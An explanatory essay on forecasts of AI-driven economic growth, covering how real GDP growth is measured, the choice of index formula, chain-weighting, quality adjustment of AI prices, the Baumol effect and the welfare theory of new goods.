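# Double-Digit Economic Growth from AI: What It Would Require and How It Would Be Measured

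## Growth rates, output measures and the thresholds in use

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. In the richest countries it has been slow and fairly steady. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates that output per person at the economic frontier has grown by about 2 percent a year over the past 150 years. The United States usually represents the frontier in such estimates.

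Some people who build AI expect much faster growth soon. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in his essay "Situational Awareness", writes that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas cite all three in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), but consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline.

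Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and will continue. They dispute only how much of it will turn into gross domestic product (GDP), and how fast, and they decline to argue about 2080 or 2100. Davidson asks whether growth could exceed 30 percent at any time before 2100, and finds this plausible but far from certain. A reader could therefore agree with both Davidson and Moll and Imas.

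The forecasts are also imprecise. The quotation from Aschenbrenner does not specify a country, a measure of output, or how long each of the "economic doublings" would take. Moll and Imas take the phrase to mean a doubling every year, or 100 percent annual growth, but an economy growing at 10 percent a year would also double within the 2030s.

### What the rate measures

GDP is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a period. Statisticians can calculate it from the producers' side as the gross value added of all resident producers, plus taxes on products, minus any subsidies not included in the products' value. This is the World Bank's definition, which accompanies *Constant GDP per capita for the United States* in FRED, the statistical database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The calculation includes no deduction for machines that wear out or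 natural resources that are used up.

Nominal GDP uses the prices of the day. Real GDP strips out price changes with a price index, the deflator, so that its growth reflects quantities and quality. (US statisticians do this by chain-weighting, which means calculating growth period by period with up-to-date spending shares.) The United States in 2025 shows how much depends on the choice of measure:

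- Nominal output grew 5.1 percent, going by FRED's *Gross National Product*. This series counts what a country's residents produce at home and abroad, and it runs close to nominal GDP.
- Real GDP grew 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). The gap between 5.1 and 2.1 is essentially inflation.
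- Real GDP per person was between 1.3 and 1.8 percent higher than a year earlier, depending on the quarter, in FRED's *Real gross domestic product per capita*. Population growth accounts for the difference from real GDP.
- Labour productivity, which is real output per hour worked, rose 2.1 percent in the nonfarm business sector. That is the official figure as the trade outlet FloorDaily reported it in *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026).
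- Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, rose 0.8 percent in the private nonfarm business sector. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026), output in that sector rose 2.6 percent and combined inputs rose 1.7 percent. TFP growth is roughly the remainder, the part of growth that extra labour and capital do not explain.

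Gross world product (GWP) is the GDP of all countries added together. Davidson uses a current growth rate of about 3 percent a year. GWP grows a little faster than output per person at the frontier because it includes population growth and catch-up growth in poorer countries.

In an ordinary year, the growth rates of these real measures are within a couple of percentage points of one another, but AI could make them differ much more. If firms made the same output with half the hours, labour productivity would double and GDP would not change. If they made more output only by installing more machines, GDP would grow and TFP might not. If a country that produces a quarter of the world's output grew by 30 percent while every other country grew by 3 percent, GWP would grow by just under 10 percent. Thirty percent growth in GWP is therefore a much stronger claim than 30 percent growth in one leading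 economy.

In 2021, U.S. growth reached double digits only in nominal terms. Nominal GDP rose 10.6 percent, according to FRED, while real GDP rose 6.2 percent (FRED, *Real Gross Domestic Product*) and TFP rose 3.9 percent (FRED, *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*). Even the real figures make 2021 look stronger than it was, because it followed a recession. In an earlier edition of FRED's per-person series, real GDP per person fell 2.6 percent in 2020 and rose 5.8 percent in 2021, which left it only about 3 percent above its 2019 level. Measuring from the prior peak, the highest output recorded before the period in question, avoids counting this kind of recovery as growth.

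US agencies publish quarterly growth at an annual rate, which is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace continued for a year. A headline of 10 percent growth therefore requires a rise of only 2.4 percent over three months. In the fourth quarter of 2025, real GDP grew 0.1 percent, or 0.5 percent at an annual rate. On 29 October 2026, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) put growth in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 3.4 percent. Real GDP per person in that quarter was 1.8 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the FRED series updated the same day.

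The figures also change after publication. The growth rate for the fourth quarter of 2025 fell from 1.4 to 0.7 to 0.5 percent in successive estimates. The 3.4 percent for the third quarter of 2026 became 4.3 percent a month later, in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). In September 2026 the agency also opened every quarter back to the start of 2021 to revision, as its *Information on 2026 Annual Updates* explains, so the 2025 growth rates above, all from the spring of 2026, predate that update. Revisions of about a percentage point will not turn 3 percent growth into 10 percent, but they could easily decide a forecast when growth lands near its threshold, so forecasters have reason to name the release as well as the measure.

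### Compounding, and thinking in levels

Growth compounds, so output growing at an annual rate *g* is (1 + *g*)ⁿ times its starting level after *n* years and doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after 15 years (start = 1) | Output after 25 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 14.2 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 | 10.8 |
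| 15% | 5.0 | 8.1 | 32.9 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51.2 | 706 |

At the 30 percent growth rate in the bottom row, an economy that produces $80,000 per person today would produce more than $56 million per person after 25 years, assuming a constant population.

For this reason Moll and Imas advise people to think in levels first, estimating how much richer a country will be in 15 years and only then working out the growth rate this implies. Someone who answers "twice as rich" has forecast growth of 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year makes the country ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Moll and Imas suspect that most people would forecast much lower growth if asked this way.

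They add that growth will not jump overnight, and a slow start means it must be faster later. If growth stays at 2 percent a year for the first five of the 15 years, output has to grow by about 6 percent a year over the remaining ten to double by the end, or by about 25 percent a year to reach ten times its starting level.

Working out the level of output that a forecast growth rate implies is a good way to check whether the forecaster really expects that level, but it is weaker evidence that the rate is wrong. Growth of 2 percent a year for 150 years multiplies output per person by about twenty, and someone in the 1870s asked about that increase might well have found it absurd too.

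### The thresholds

"Double-digit growth" means real output growth of at least 10 percent a year. The literature on AI more often uses a higher threshold, "explosive growth", which Davidson defines as growth in gross world product (GWP) of more than 30 percent a year. That is about ten times the present rate and would continue a historical pattern. By his account, GWP growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, and a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. His colleague Ajeya Cotra defines "transformative AI" by a slightly lower threshold, growth of roughly 20 to 30 percent a year.

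Davidson contrasts explosive growth with a "standard story", in which growth would stay near 2 percent, slow down, or rise to about 4 percent. Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5 percent is at the top edge of the standard story. Amodei's 10 to 15 percent is well above it and would be the fastest sustained growth any frontier economy has had, but would still be well short of explosive.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a stricter definition, under which growth is explosive when real GWP in a year exceeds 130 percent of its maximum over all previous years. While output is rising steadily, last year's output is the maximum, and the test is the same as Davidson's. The two tests can give different results after a disaster. If GWP fell from a record 100 to 70 and then recovered to 98, it would have grown by 40 percent in the recovery year, enough to meet Davidson's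 threshold as worded, but Erdil and Besiroglu's rule would require it to pass 130. They also specify that output means output as statistical agencies would measure it under conditions at least as good as those in today's frontier economies, with new products included and prices sampled often enough.

In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different kind of test to define a slow or fast "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Earlier definitions used durations alone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries and fast if it took minutes to days. As quoted by the research group AI Impacts, Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.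 The order matters because a one-year doubling also lies within a four-year interval in which output at least doubles, unless output falls in the other years. Christiano applies the same rule to an eight-year doubling and a two-year one.

A takeoff that is slow by this test can still be very abrupt. The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a case in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 100 and AI output starts at a little over 1, total output runs 101, 104, 111, 133, 200, 400. Annual growth rises from 2 percent to 100 percent in five years. Output first doubles in one year when it goes from 200 to 400. In the four years before that, it rose from 101 to 200, just short of double. With even slight growth in human output, it would have doubled in those four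 years, and the takeoff would count as slow.

Christiano's test cannot distinguish a slow takeoff from a fast one at the growth rates in the lower range of forecasts. Output must grow by an average of about 19 percent a year to double in four years. An economy growing at a steady 15 percent would never double in four years, let alone in one, so Amodei's forecast could come true in full without settling which kind of takeoff had occurred.

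None of these thresholds requires growth to continue beyond the interval it measures. Sustained growth means growth that stays above a stated rate for a stated number of years, and ten years is a reasonable minimum. The table applies four conditions to invented ten-year paths of world output.

| Path of world output | Grows over 30% in some year | Exceeds 130% of prior peak in some year | Doubles within four years | Grows at least 10% in all ten years |
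|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year at 35%, then nine at 3% | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A 30% fall, a 40% rebound, then eight years at 3% | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ten years at 15% | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ten years at 20% | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ten years at 35% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the top row, a single year meets both definitions of explosive growth, although output ends the decade only 76 percent higher. Growth of 20 percent a year for ten years multiplies output sixfold but meets neither definition. One year can also account for most of a four-year doubling, as when output grows by 90 percent and then by 3 percent a year for three years. Moll and Imas's own wager is that US real GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033, so they would lose it if growth reached 15 percent in any one year.

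### Level effects and lasting growth

A one-time rise in output, or level effect, lifts the growth rate only while it is happening. Suppose two economies each start with an output of 100 and have been growing at 2 percent a year. In the first, automation raises output by half over five years, on top of the usual 2 percent, and then adds nothing more. Growth is 10.6 percent a year for those five years, then returns to 2 percent. In the second, growth rises to 5 percent, well short of double digits, and stays there. After five years the first economy leads by 166 to 128. The second catches up in year 14, and after 25 years it leads by 339 to 246.

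One of Erdil and Besiroglu's arguments for explosive growth relies on a level effect. They argue that automating a large share of work within a short time could cause a surge in output, though they grant that the surge may be temporary. Suppose that automation tripled world output over four years, on top of 3 percent trend growth, and that growth then returned to 3 percent. Output would grow by about 36 percent a year during the surge, which is explosive by their definition and by Davidson's. Growth over the whole decade would average 15 percent a year. This would just about fulfill a forecast of 15 percent average growth over ten years, but a forecast of 15 percent growth in every year would fail in the fifth.

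## Index theory: how a real growth rate is calculated

An economy that produced only wheat would grow at whatever rate its harvest grew. Real economies produce millions of goods and services that have no common unit, so statisticians average the growth rates of the separate goods, weighting each by its spending share, the fraction of total spending that goes to it. Over a very short interval, the growth rate of output is

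*g* = *s*₁*g*₁ + *s*₂*g*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*g*ₙ

where *g*ᵢ is the growth in the quantity of good *i* and *s*ᵢ is its spending share. If a good accounts for 20 percent of spending, a 1 percent increase in its quantity adds 0.2 percent to output.

The case for these weights assumes that people choose freely at given prices, buying each good up to the point where the last dollar spent on it is worth as much as the last dollar spent on anything else. A good's spending share then measures how much a 1 percent increase in its quantity is worth, relative to a 1 percent increase in everything. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) shows that the formula tracks people's well-being exactly if they all have the same homothetic preferences, meaning that they divide their budget in the same proportions at every income. The formula then gives the "true index" for those preferences, which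 is the factor by which all of people's original purchases would have to grow to make them as well off as they are now. Without these conditions, measured growth can depend on the order in which goods improve.

### Four ways to average over a year

Spending shares change all the time, but statisticians observe prices and quantities only at intervals. To compare two years, they have to use the first year's shares, the second year's, or a mixture of the two. In the formulas below, *r* is the ratio of a good's quantity in the second year to its quantity in the first, *s*⁰ and *s*¹ are its spending shares in the first and second years, and Σ and Π are the sum and product over all goods. The four standard indices are as follows.

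| Index | Ratio of new output to old | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres (*L*) | Σ *s*⁰*r* | Values both years' output at first-year prices |
| Paasche (*P*) | 1 / Σ (*s*¹/*r*) | Values both years' output at second-year prices |
| Fisher | √(*L* × *P*) | Takes the geometric mean of Laspeyres and Paasche |
| Törnqvist | Π *r*^((*s*⁰ + *s*¹)/2) | Weights each good by the average of its two shares |

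*Estimating Methods* (2023), the handbook of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, illustrates the calculation with two fruits. People buy 10 apples at 20 cents and 30 oranges at 10 cents in the first year, then 20 apples at 25 cents and 20 oranges at 20 cents in the second. Spending rises 80 percent, from $5 to $9. Purchases valued at first-year prices rise 20 percent, while purchases valued at second-year prices rise 6 percent. The Fisher index gives an increase of 12.7 percent.

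The United Nations' *Measuring prices, volumes and productivity*, a draft chapter of the 2025 international standard for national accounts, treats the two years' weights as equally justifiable, so neither of the first two answers is wrong. The Laspeyres figure is usually higher because buyers shift towards goods that have become relatively cheap, and first-year prices give those goods more weight. Fisher and Törnqvist treat the two years alike and, according to the chapter, should differ very little from each other.

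The United States uses the Fisher index. BEA starts with the dollars spent on each detailed category of goods and, in most cases, divides them by a price index for that category to get a quantity. It then calculates a Fisher index for each pair of adjacent years, so growth from 2014 to 2015 depends only on prices in those two years. BEA multiplies these yearly ratios together to produce the long series, a step known as the "chaining" in "chain-weighting". The Fisher formula also splits nominal growth exactly into a quantity ratio and a price ratio. In the fruit example, the quantity ratio of 1.127 times the price ratio of 1.597 equals the spending ratio of 1.8.

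### Why fixed base years had to go

Until 1996, BEA valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year. This method is simple, but the growth rate it produces depends on which base year the agency picks. *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (Whelan 2000) calculates US real GDP growth for 1998 using four base years: 4.5 percent at 1995 prices, 6.5 percent at 1990 prices, 18.8 percent at 1980 prices and 37.4 percent at 1970 prices. The last figure meets the usual threshold for explosive growth.

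Computers are the main reason. The price of a given amount of computing power fell enormously after 1970, and people bought far more of it. At 1970 prices, the extra computing bought in 1998 would be worth a huge amount. But as Whelan himself objects, people would never have bought that much at those prices, so a calculation that combines 1998 quantities with 1970 prices describes an economy that could not exist.

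Using a base year's prices understates growth in the years before it, because those prices give too little weight to goods that were still expensive at the time. Charles Jones's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* (2002) reports that US manufacturing output grew 1.7 percent a year between 1977 and 1987 at 1987 prices, but 2.7 percent with chain-weighting. BEA used to move the base year forward about every five years, which each time lowered measured growth for recent years and revised it for earlier ones. Whelan estimates that by the late 1990s such a move would have cut published growth for recent years by more than two percentage points.

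Components of real GDP add up to the total when prices are fixed, but not when the data are chained. Subtracting one chained series from another can therefore give a badly misleading estimate of how much growth comes from AI. Real GDP grew 3.8 percent a year over 1996–98. Whelan shows that subtracting real computer output from real GDP leaves growth of only 2.1 percent, as though computers had supplied nearly half the growth. The correct method removes computers before chaining and leaves 3.2 percent. Computer output grew 60 percent a year and contributed 0.6 percentage points to GDP growth. BEA publishes contributions of this kind for the major components of GDP, and these are the appropriate figures for measuring a component's share of growth.

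### A worked example with very fast growth

Forecasters can ignore the choice of index at ordinary growth rates. A simple example economy shows why the choice would matter if AI made some goods abundant very quickly.

In a simple example, two goods, A and B, each start with half of all spending. Their elasticity of substitution is 0.5, so they are complements: when the price of A relative to B falls by 1 percent, people raise their purchases of A relative to B by only about half a percent. In one year the quantity of A rises tenfold and the quantity of B stays the same. With this elasticity, the relative price of A has to fall to a hundredth of what it was for people to buy ten times as much. Spending on A is then ten times a hundredth, or a tenth, of spending on B, and A's share of spending drops from 50 to 9 percent.

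| Index | Calculation | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.50 | 450% |
| Paasche | 1 / (0.091/10 + 0.909/1) = 1.09 | 9% |
| Fisher | √(5.50 × 1.09) = 2.45 | 145% |
| Törnqvist | 10^((0.5 + 0.091)/2) = 1.97 | 97% |
| True index for these preferences | 1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5/1) = 1.82 | 82% |

Every row uses the same prices and quantities. The Fisher and Törnqvist growth rates, which are normally close, differ by 48 percentage points, and both are too high. A forecast that output would double that year would be correct under Fisher but narrowly wrong under Törnqvist. A forecast of double-digit growth would be wrong only under Paasche.

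If the quantity of A rises by 4 percent instead, Laspeyres gives growth of 2.00 percent, Paasche gives 1.92 percent, and the other three indices all give 1.96 percent. The indices differ only because the quantities of the two goods grow at different rates, and here those rates are close. For small changes, the gap between Laspeyres and Paasche grows with the square of the difference between those rates, so doubling the difference makes the gap about four times as large. The gap therefore stays negligible until overall growth is well above 2 percent, then widens quickly.

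More frequent measurement would make the indices converge. If A's tenfold rise happens at a steady pace through the year, statisticians could divide the year into shorter periods, calculate an index for each, and chain the results.

| Links in the year | Laspeyres | Paasche | Fisher | Törnqvist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450% | 9% | 145% | 97% |
| 2 | 216% | 28% | 101% | 85% |
| 4 | 136% | 48% | 87% | 83% |
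| 12 | 97% | 69% | 82% | 82% |

With monthly links, the Fisher and Törnqvist indices both match the true figure of 82 percent to the nearest percentage point. As the periods shrink further, all four indices converge on the true figure because their formulas approach the one at the start of this section.

This works because A moves steadily in one direction. Suppose its quantity rose tenfold one year and fell back to its old level the next, with prices following. A chained Laspeyres index would put output at five times its starting level, even though quantities and prices were back where they started. A Fisher index would return to its starting level. The United Nations chapter recommends annual chaining partly for this reason. Technological progress seldom reverses, but monthly and quarterly data fluctuate with the seasons, and chaining them without seasonal adjustment can make the index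 less accurate.

US practice lies in between. BEA calculates quarterly growth using the weights of adjacent quarters, and its first figure for a full year is the average of those quarterly indices. At the next annual update, it calculates a single link between the two years and adjusts the quarters to fit. This changes almost nothing at normal growth rates. But if A grew tenfold a year throughout both years, switching to the annual link could raise the published growth rate from about 80 percent to more than 150 percent. An agency facing such growth would presumably change its methods, but a forecaster cannot know in advance when or how.

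### The Baumol effect

In the example, spending shifts from the good that has become abundant to the one that has not. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who observed that services such as live music become more expensive relative to manufactured goods because the hours they require hardly fall. If people keep buying these services, they take up a growing share of spending. Growth is an average weighted by spending, so it increasingly reflects the goods that improve slowly.

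In the two-good economy this happens fast. If A's quantity rises tenfold again in each of the next two years, true growth falls from 82 percent to 9 percent and then to 0.9 percent. Output never rises above twice its starting level, however much A the economy produces.

The outcome depends on how readily people substitute one good for the other. In an example from Jones, an economy produces computers and oranges. The number of computers rises 10 percent a year, the number of oranges never changes, and people always spend half their income on each, which implies an elasticity of substitution of one. The table adds elasticities of 2 and 0.5, along with the old method of fixed prices.

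| Method and elasticity of substitution | Growth in year 1 | Year 26 | Year 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed year-1 prices, elasticity of one | 5.0% | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| Chained, elasticity of 2 | 4.9% | 7.6% | 9.1% |
| Chained, elasticity of one | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Chained, elasticity of 0.5 | 4.8% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

With fixed prices, growth rises towards the computer sector's 10 percent even though people still spend half their money on oranges. With chaining, growth moves towards the fast sector's rate, the slow sector's rate or neither, depending on how people divide their spending. The bottom row shows the Baumol effect, which requires an elasticity below one. Chaining alone does not produce it.

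US data from the computer boom look more like the second row. Whelan finds that information-processing equipment rose from 22 percent of spending on business equipment in 1970 to 34 percent in 1998, even as its relative price fell sharply. In Jones's figures, investment in equipment and software rose from about 6 percent of nominal GDP in 1950 to about 10 percent in 2000. The fast-improving good gained weight in spending for decades, but new uses for computers may explain some of the increase, so the figures do not establish an elasticity. Whether AI would follow the same pattern depends mostly on which tasks remain hard to automate, which is a question for growth theory.

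### Does real GDP hide technological revolutions?

Some writers on AI think that real GDP would barely reflect even an enormous technological change. The best-known version of this argument is *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021), by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. He lists a laptop, a music service, noise-cancelling earbuds, a smartphone and an internet connection, and guesses that the equivalent of any one of them would have cost at least a hundred times an average person's annual income in 1960, if it was possible at all. Yet US real GDP has grown only about sixfold since 1960.

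Wentworth's explanation is that statisticians value past output at recent prices. He imagines an economy that produces three units each of apples and brass, all at $1. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and production of brass rises to 15 units. Output grows by 200 percent at the old prices but only 36 percent at the new ones. The more a good's price falls, the less it counts when output is valued at recent prices, so real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. Wentworth concludes that the historical smoothness of GDP is almost no guide to whether AI progress will be smooth. He expects GDP to look smooth even after a massive jump in AI, because statisticians would calculate it at post-jump prices.

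For the brass economy, BEA would instead publish the Fisher figure of 102 percent, rather than the Laspeyres figure of 200 percent or the Paasche figure of 36 percent, so measured output roughly doubles. If brass later became almost free, its weight in future growth would shrink, but that doubling would stay in the series because each link uses only the prices of its own two years. The same holds for a sudden jump in AI. In the example with goods A and B, growth is 9 percent at post-jump prices (the Paasche figure) and 145 percent by the US method.

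Data from the computer boom show that chained GDP does reflect rapid growth in a small sector. Computer output growing 60 percent a year added 0.6 percentage points to growth, which implies that computers made up only about 1 percent of spending. They still supplied about a sixth of US growth in 1996–98.

Wentworth notes in a disclaimer that BEA switched to chaining in 1996. He says he experimented with the method and found a similar lesson for long-run growth, though he allows that rapid growth in one sector raises chained GDP for a few years, until prices have fallen far enough. This weaker claim is right whenever the Baumol effect operates. As a good's share of spending shrinks, its fast growth adds less to total growth, and a good that starts with a small share may never add much. If A had begun with 1 percent of spending instead of half, even an unlimited supply of it would have raised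 true output by only 1 percent. A smooth GDP series is therefore poor evidence that every technology behind it improved smoothly.

GDP has not necessarily missed something in these cases. With an elasticity of 0.5, people who already have plenty of A gain little from more of it, so the true index rises as little as GDP does. Wentworth grants in an update that price is a poor proxy for value, whichever year's prices one uses, but he still prefers 1960 prices as a guide to how strange the present would look to someone from 1960. They may be a good guide to that, but then 37.4 percent would be a fair description of growth in 1998, and a forecast of 30 percent growth from AI would not predict anything unusual.

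### Quality adjustment and the price of AI

The calculations so far assume that statisticians can count quantities, but for most goods they have to divide spending by a price index instead, so any error in the index becomes an error in the quantity. Goods that keep improving are the hardest case. If this year's laptop costs $1,000, the same as last year's, but has extra memory worth $100, its quality-adjusted price has fallen by 10 percent, and it counts as 11 percent more output than last year's.

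BEA describes three main ways to make this adjustment:

- A matched-model index compares the price of exactly the same product in both periods. This suits standardized products, but is less accurate when products change quickly.
- Attribute-cost adjustment puts a dollar value on each changed feature, using prices from manufacturers or price-comparison sites. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses it for computers in the consumer price index.
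- The hedonic method estimates by regression how prices vary with a product's features, and uses the result to separate changes in quality from changes in price.

The method used to measure prices can greatly affect the calculated growth rate, even when the goods produced are the same. Whelan attributes much of the late-1990s trouble with fixed base years to BEA's adoption of hedonic prices for computers in the 1980s, which showed how far the price of computing power had fallen.

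AI raises the same problem. Suppose a company keeps its subscription at $20 a month and replaces the underlying model with a much better one. If statisticians treat this as the same service, neither its price nor real output per subscriber has changed. If they judge the new model to be worth twice as much, the quality-adjusted price has halved and real output per subscriber has doubled. A hedonic index would need a list of the features users pay for, and an index based on price per word of output would differ greatly from one based on price per completed task.

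The effect on GDP depends on AI's share of spending and on the index formula. In every row of the table, AI services account for 0.5 percent of final spending in both years, total spending grows by 4 percent, and the quantity of everything else grows by 2 percent. The rows differ only in the AI price index.

| Change in the AI price index over the year | Real GDP growth, annual Fisher | Real GDP growth, Törnqvist |
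|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 50% fall | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 90% fall | 4.6% | 3.2% |
| 99% fall | 25% | 4.4% |

Dollar spending is the same in every row, so differences in measured growth come only from the deflator. Because AI's share of spending is constant, the Törnqvist column is also the true index. A 99 percent fall in quality-adjusted AI prices would add 2.4 percentage points to true growth, but a single annual Fisher link would put growth at 25 percent. The statistics could therefore show double-digit growth without any comparable gain in what people have. Quarterly or monthly links would remove most of this overstatement.

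## Welfare theory: new goods and growth that GDP does not show

A perfect price index for AI would remove the errors in the previous table. Trammell argues that real GDP would still be a poor guide to prosperity, because its formula tracks well-being only if everyone has the same homothetic preferences. With such preferences, people facing the same prices would spend the same share of their income on each good, however rich they were. Nobody has preferences like these, since a starving person spends a larger share of income on food than a billionaire does.

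He accepts that GDP and prosperity go together when we compare countries in the same year, years within a single decade, or distant periods in one country's history. But he thinks the link is weak across possible technology paths, the different futures that could follow from today. A forecast of growth from AI describes one of those futures by its GDP, so on his view it may be a poor guide to how well people will live in it.

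Economists have many other complaints about GDP, such as its omission of housework and free apps. Trammell thinks these flaws could in principle be fixed by using surveys to estimate what people would pay for the missing items.

### Why the index works under homothetic preferences

Suppose a function *U* ranks every combination of goods in the order people prefer. If their preferences are homothetic, it is possible to choose *U* so that doubling every quantity doubles *U*. When people choose freely, each good's price is proportional to its marginal utility *U*ᵢ, the extra *U* from one more unit. Putting marginal utilities in place of prices in the spending shares turns the growth formula into

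*g* = Σ *U*ᵢ*x*ᵢ*g*ᵢ / Σ *U*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

where *x*ᵢ is the quantity of good *i* and *g*ᵢ is its growth rate. Since *x*ᵢ*g*ᵢ is the amount by which the quantity rises per unit of time, the numerator is the speed at which *U* is rising. The denominator equals *U*, by a theorem of Euler's about functions that double when all their inputs double. Measured growth is therefore exactly the growth rate of *U*. (*U* is only a ranking, so a doubling of output does not mean that people are twice as happy.)

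*U* depends only on today's quantities, so the index does too, and the order in which the goods improved doesn't matter. Spending shares can still change as the goods improve. In the previous section's economy of goods A and B, abundance of A moved spending to B. Each good's growth therefore counts for more if the other grows first, and with homothetic preferences the total is the same in either order.

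If people also divide their budgets differently as their incomes change, measured growth can depend on the path the economy takes between two dates. In an interview with the research group Epoch AI, Trammell imagines two histories of the United States that are physically identical in 1950 and again in 2025. In one, the iPhone comes out in 1971 and the microwave in 2006. Statisticians could calculate different growth rates for the two histories. This path-dependence would remain even if they observed every price and quantity continuously and without error.

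### A new good that lowers growth

In Trammell's simplest example, an economy produces only food, and output grows 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and output of quartets, once established, grows 1 percent a year. People can get only so much utility in a day from eating more apples or hearing the same performance again. As food becomes abundant, they shift their spending to quartets. GDP growth is the spending-weighted average of the two growth rates, so it falls towards 1 percent.

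*When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) uses a version in which workers divide their time between the two goods, and the 5 and 1 percent are growth rates of output per worker. The table gives an illustrative numerical example. A quantity *c* of either good gives utility of *c*/(1 + *c*), so the utility from each good is always below 1. When quartets arrive, the workforce can make 10 units of food, and quartets are just expensive enough that nobody buys one yet.

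| Years after the invention | Food's share of spending | GDP growth | Real GDP with quartets | Real GDP without | Utility with quartets | Utility without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5.0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 25 | 52% | 3.1% | 2.6 | 3.4 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 27% | 2.1% | 4.9 | 11.5 | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 7% | 1.3% | 10.7 | 131.5 | 1.16 | 1.00 |

After a century, the economy with quartets has less than a tenth of the other economy's GDP. Yet its people must be at least as well off, because they could still have every worker produce food, but they choose not to.

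This is the Baumol effect again. In the earlier examples, where preferences were homothetic, well-being slowed along with GDP, but here GDP growth slows because people have gained something new. A better method of valuing new goods would not help, because quartets are so expensive when they first appear that there is no unmeasured benefit at that moment.

The same numbers show how strongly measured real GDP can depend on the path an economy takes. Suppose that after year 100, food productivity stops growing and quartets become steadily harder to perform, until nobody buys them. Every worker goes back to producing food, and the economy ends up producing 131.5 times as much food as at the start and nothing else, just like the economy that never had quartets. But because statisticians would give the shrinking output of quartets a large weight throughout the decline, they would put real GDP at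 about a quarter of its starting level, compared with 131.5 times its starting level in the economy without quartets.

With more goods, prosperity and GDP growth can move in opposite directions. Trammell supposes that output of food grows 5 percent a year, quartets 2.5 percent, haircuts 1.67 percent, and each later invention more slowly. If society stops after *n* inventions, long-run GDP growth is 5/*n* percent, so each new good makes people better off but slows growth. In any given year, countries with higher GDP would still be more prosperous, so the correlation between GDP and living standards does not show that faster GDP growth means greater gains in prosperity.

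Whether new goods grow more slowly than old ones is an empirical question, and Trammell grants that semiconductors have improved far faster than musical performances. He offers two reasons why a burst of invention might still hold growth down. First, researchers who work on more goods have less time for each. Second, where productivity comes from practice, firms may improve a new product made in small numbers more slowly than one past the prototype stage.

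### Goods that become free one after another

Trammell's more extreme example shows that the slowdown can occur even without goods like quartets, which never become cheap to perform. It has an endless series of goods, and productivity in each eventually rises without limit. At time *t*, productivity in making good *n* is 1/(*n* − *t*), until at time *n* the good becomes free in unlimited quantities. He compares this to books. Anyone can open endless digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* for free, so readers spend their money on new books.

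Each good gives utility of 1 − *e*^(−*x*), which again has a ceiling of 1, and total spending is fixed at one quarter. Let *i* = *n* − *t*, the time left before a good becomes free. People do best by buying a quantity −ln *i* of each good for which *i* is between 0 and 1, and none of the goods further off. Growth then follows from two quantities:

- A good's spending share is −4*i* ln *i*. It is close to zero when people first buy the good, rises to a peak, and falls back to zero as the good becomes free.
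- Its quantity grows at a rate of −1/(*i* ln *i*). This is fastest at the beginning and end of the good's paid life, when its share is smallest.

Multiplying the two gives exactly 4 for every good. Measured growth, added up over all the goods people pay for, is always 4, or 400 percent, per unit of time.

The 400 percent figure is a continuous growth rate per unit of time, where one unit is the time a good takes to go from its first sale to being free. Over one unit, output grows by a factor of *e*⁴, or about 55. The length of a unit in years is arbitrary. If it is 200 years, output grows about 2 percent a year, and if it is one year, output grows 55-fold every year. The figure is therefore consistent with either slow or fast annual growth.

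GDP grows at a constant rate even though the output of every good explodes in turn, because people have stopped spending money on each good by the time its output explodes. Under the example's utility function, well-being also rises steadily, by one unit per unit of time, as each newly free good reaches its ceiling.

The example assumes that goods become free at a steady pace. If AI made them become free ten times as fast, measured GDP growth would also be ten times as fast, rising from 2 percent a year to 20 percent. The example therefore shows that explosive growth in the output of particular goods need not mean explosive GDP growth, but it gives no reason to expect GDP growth to stay at 2 percent if invention itself accelerates.

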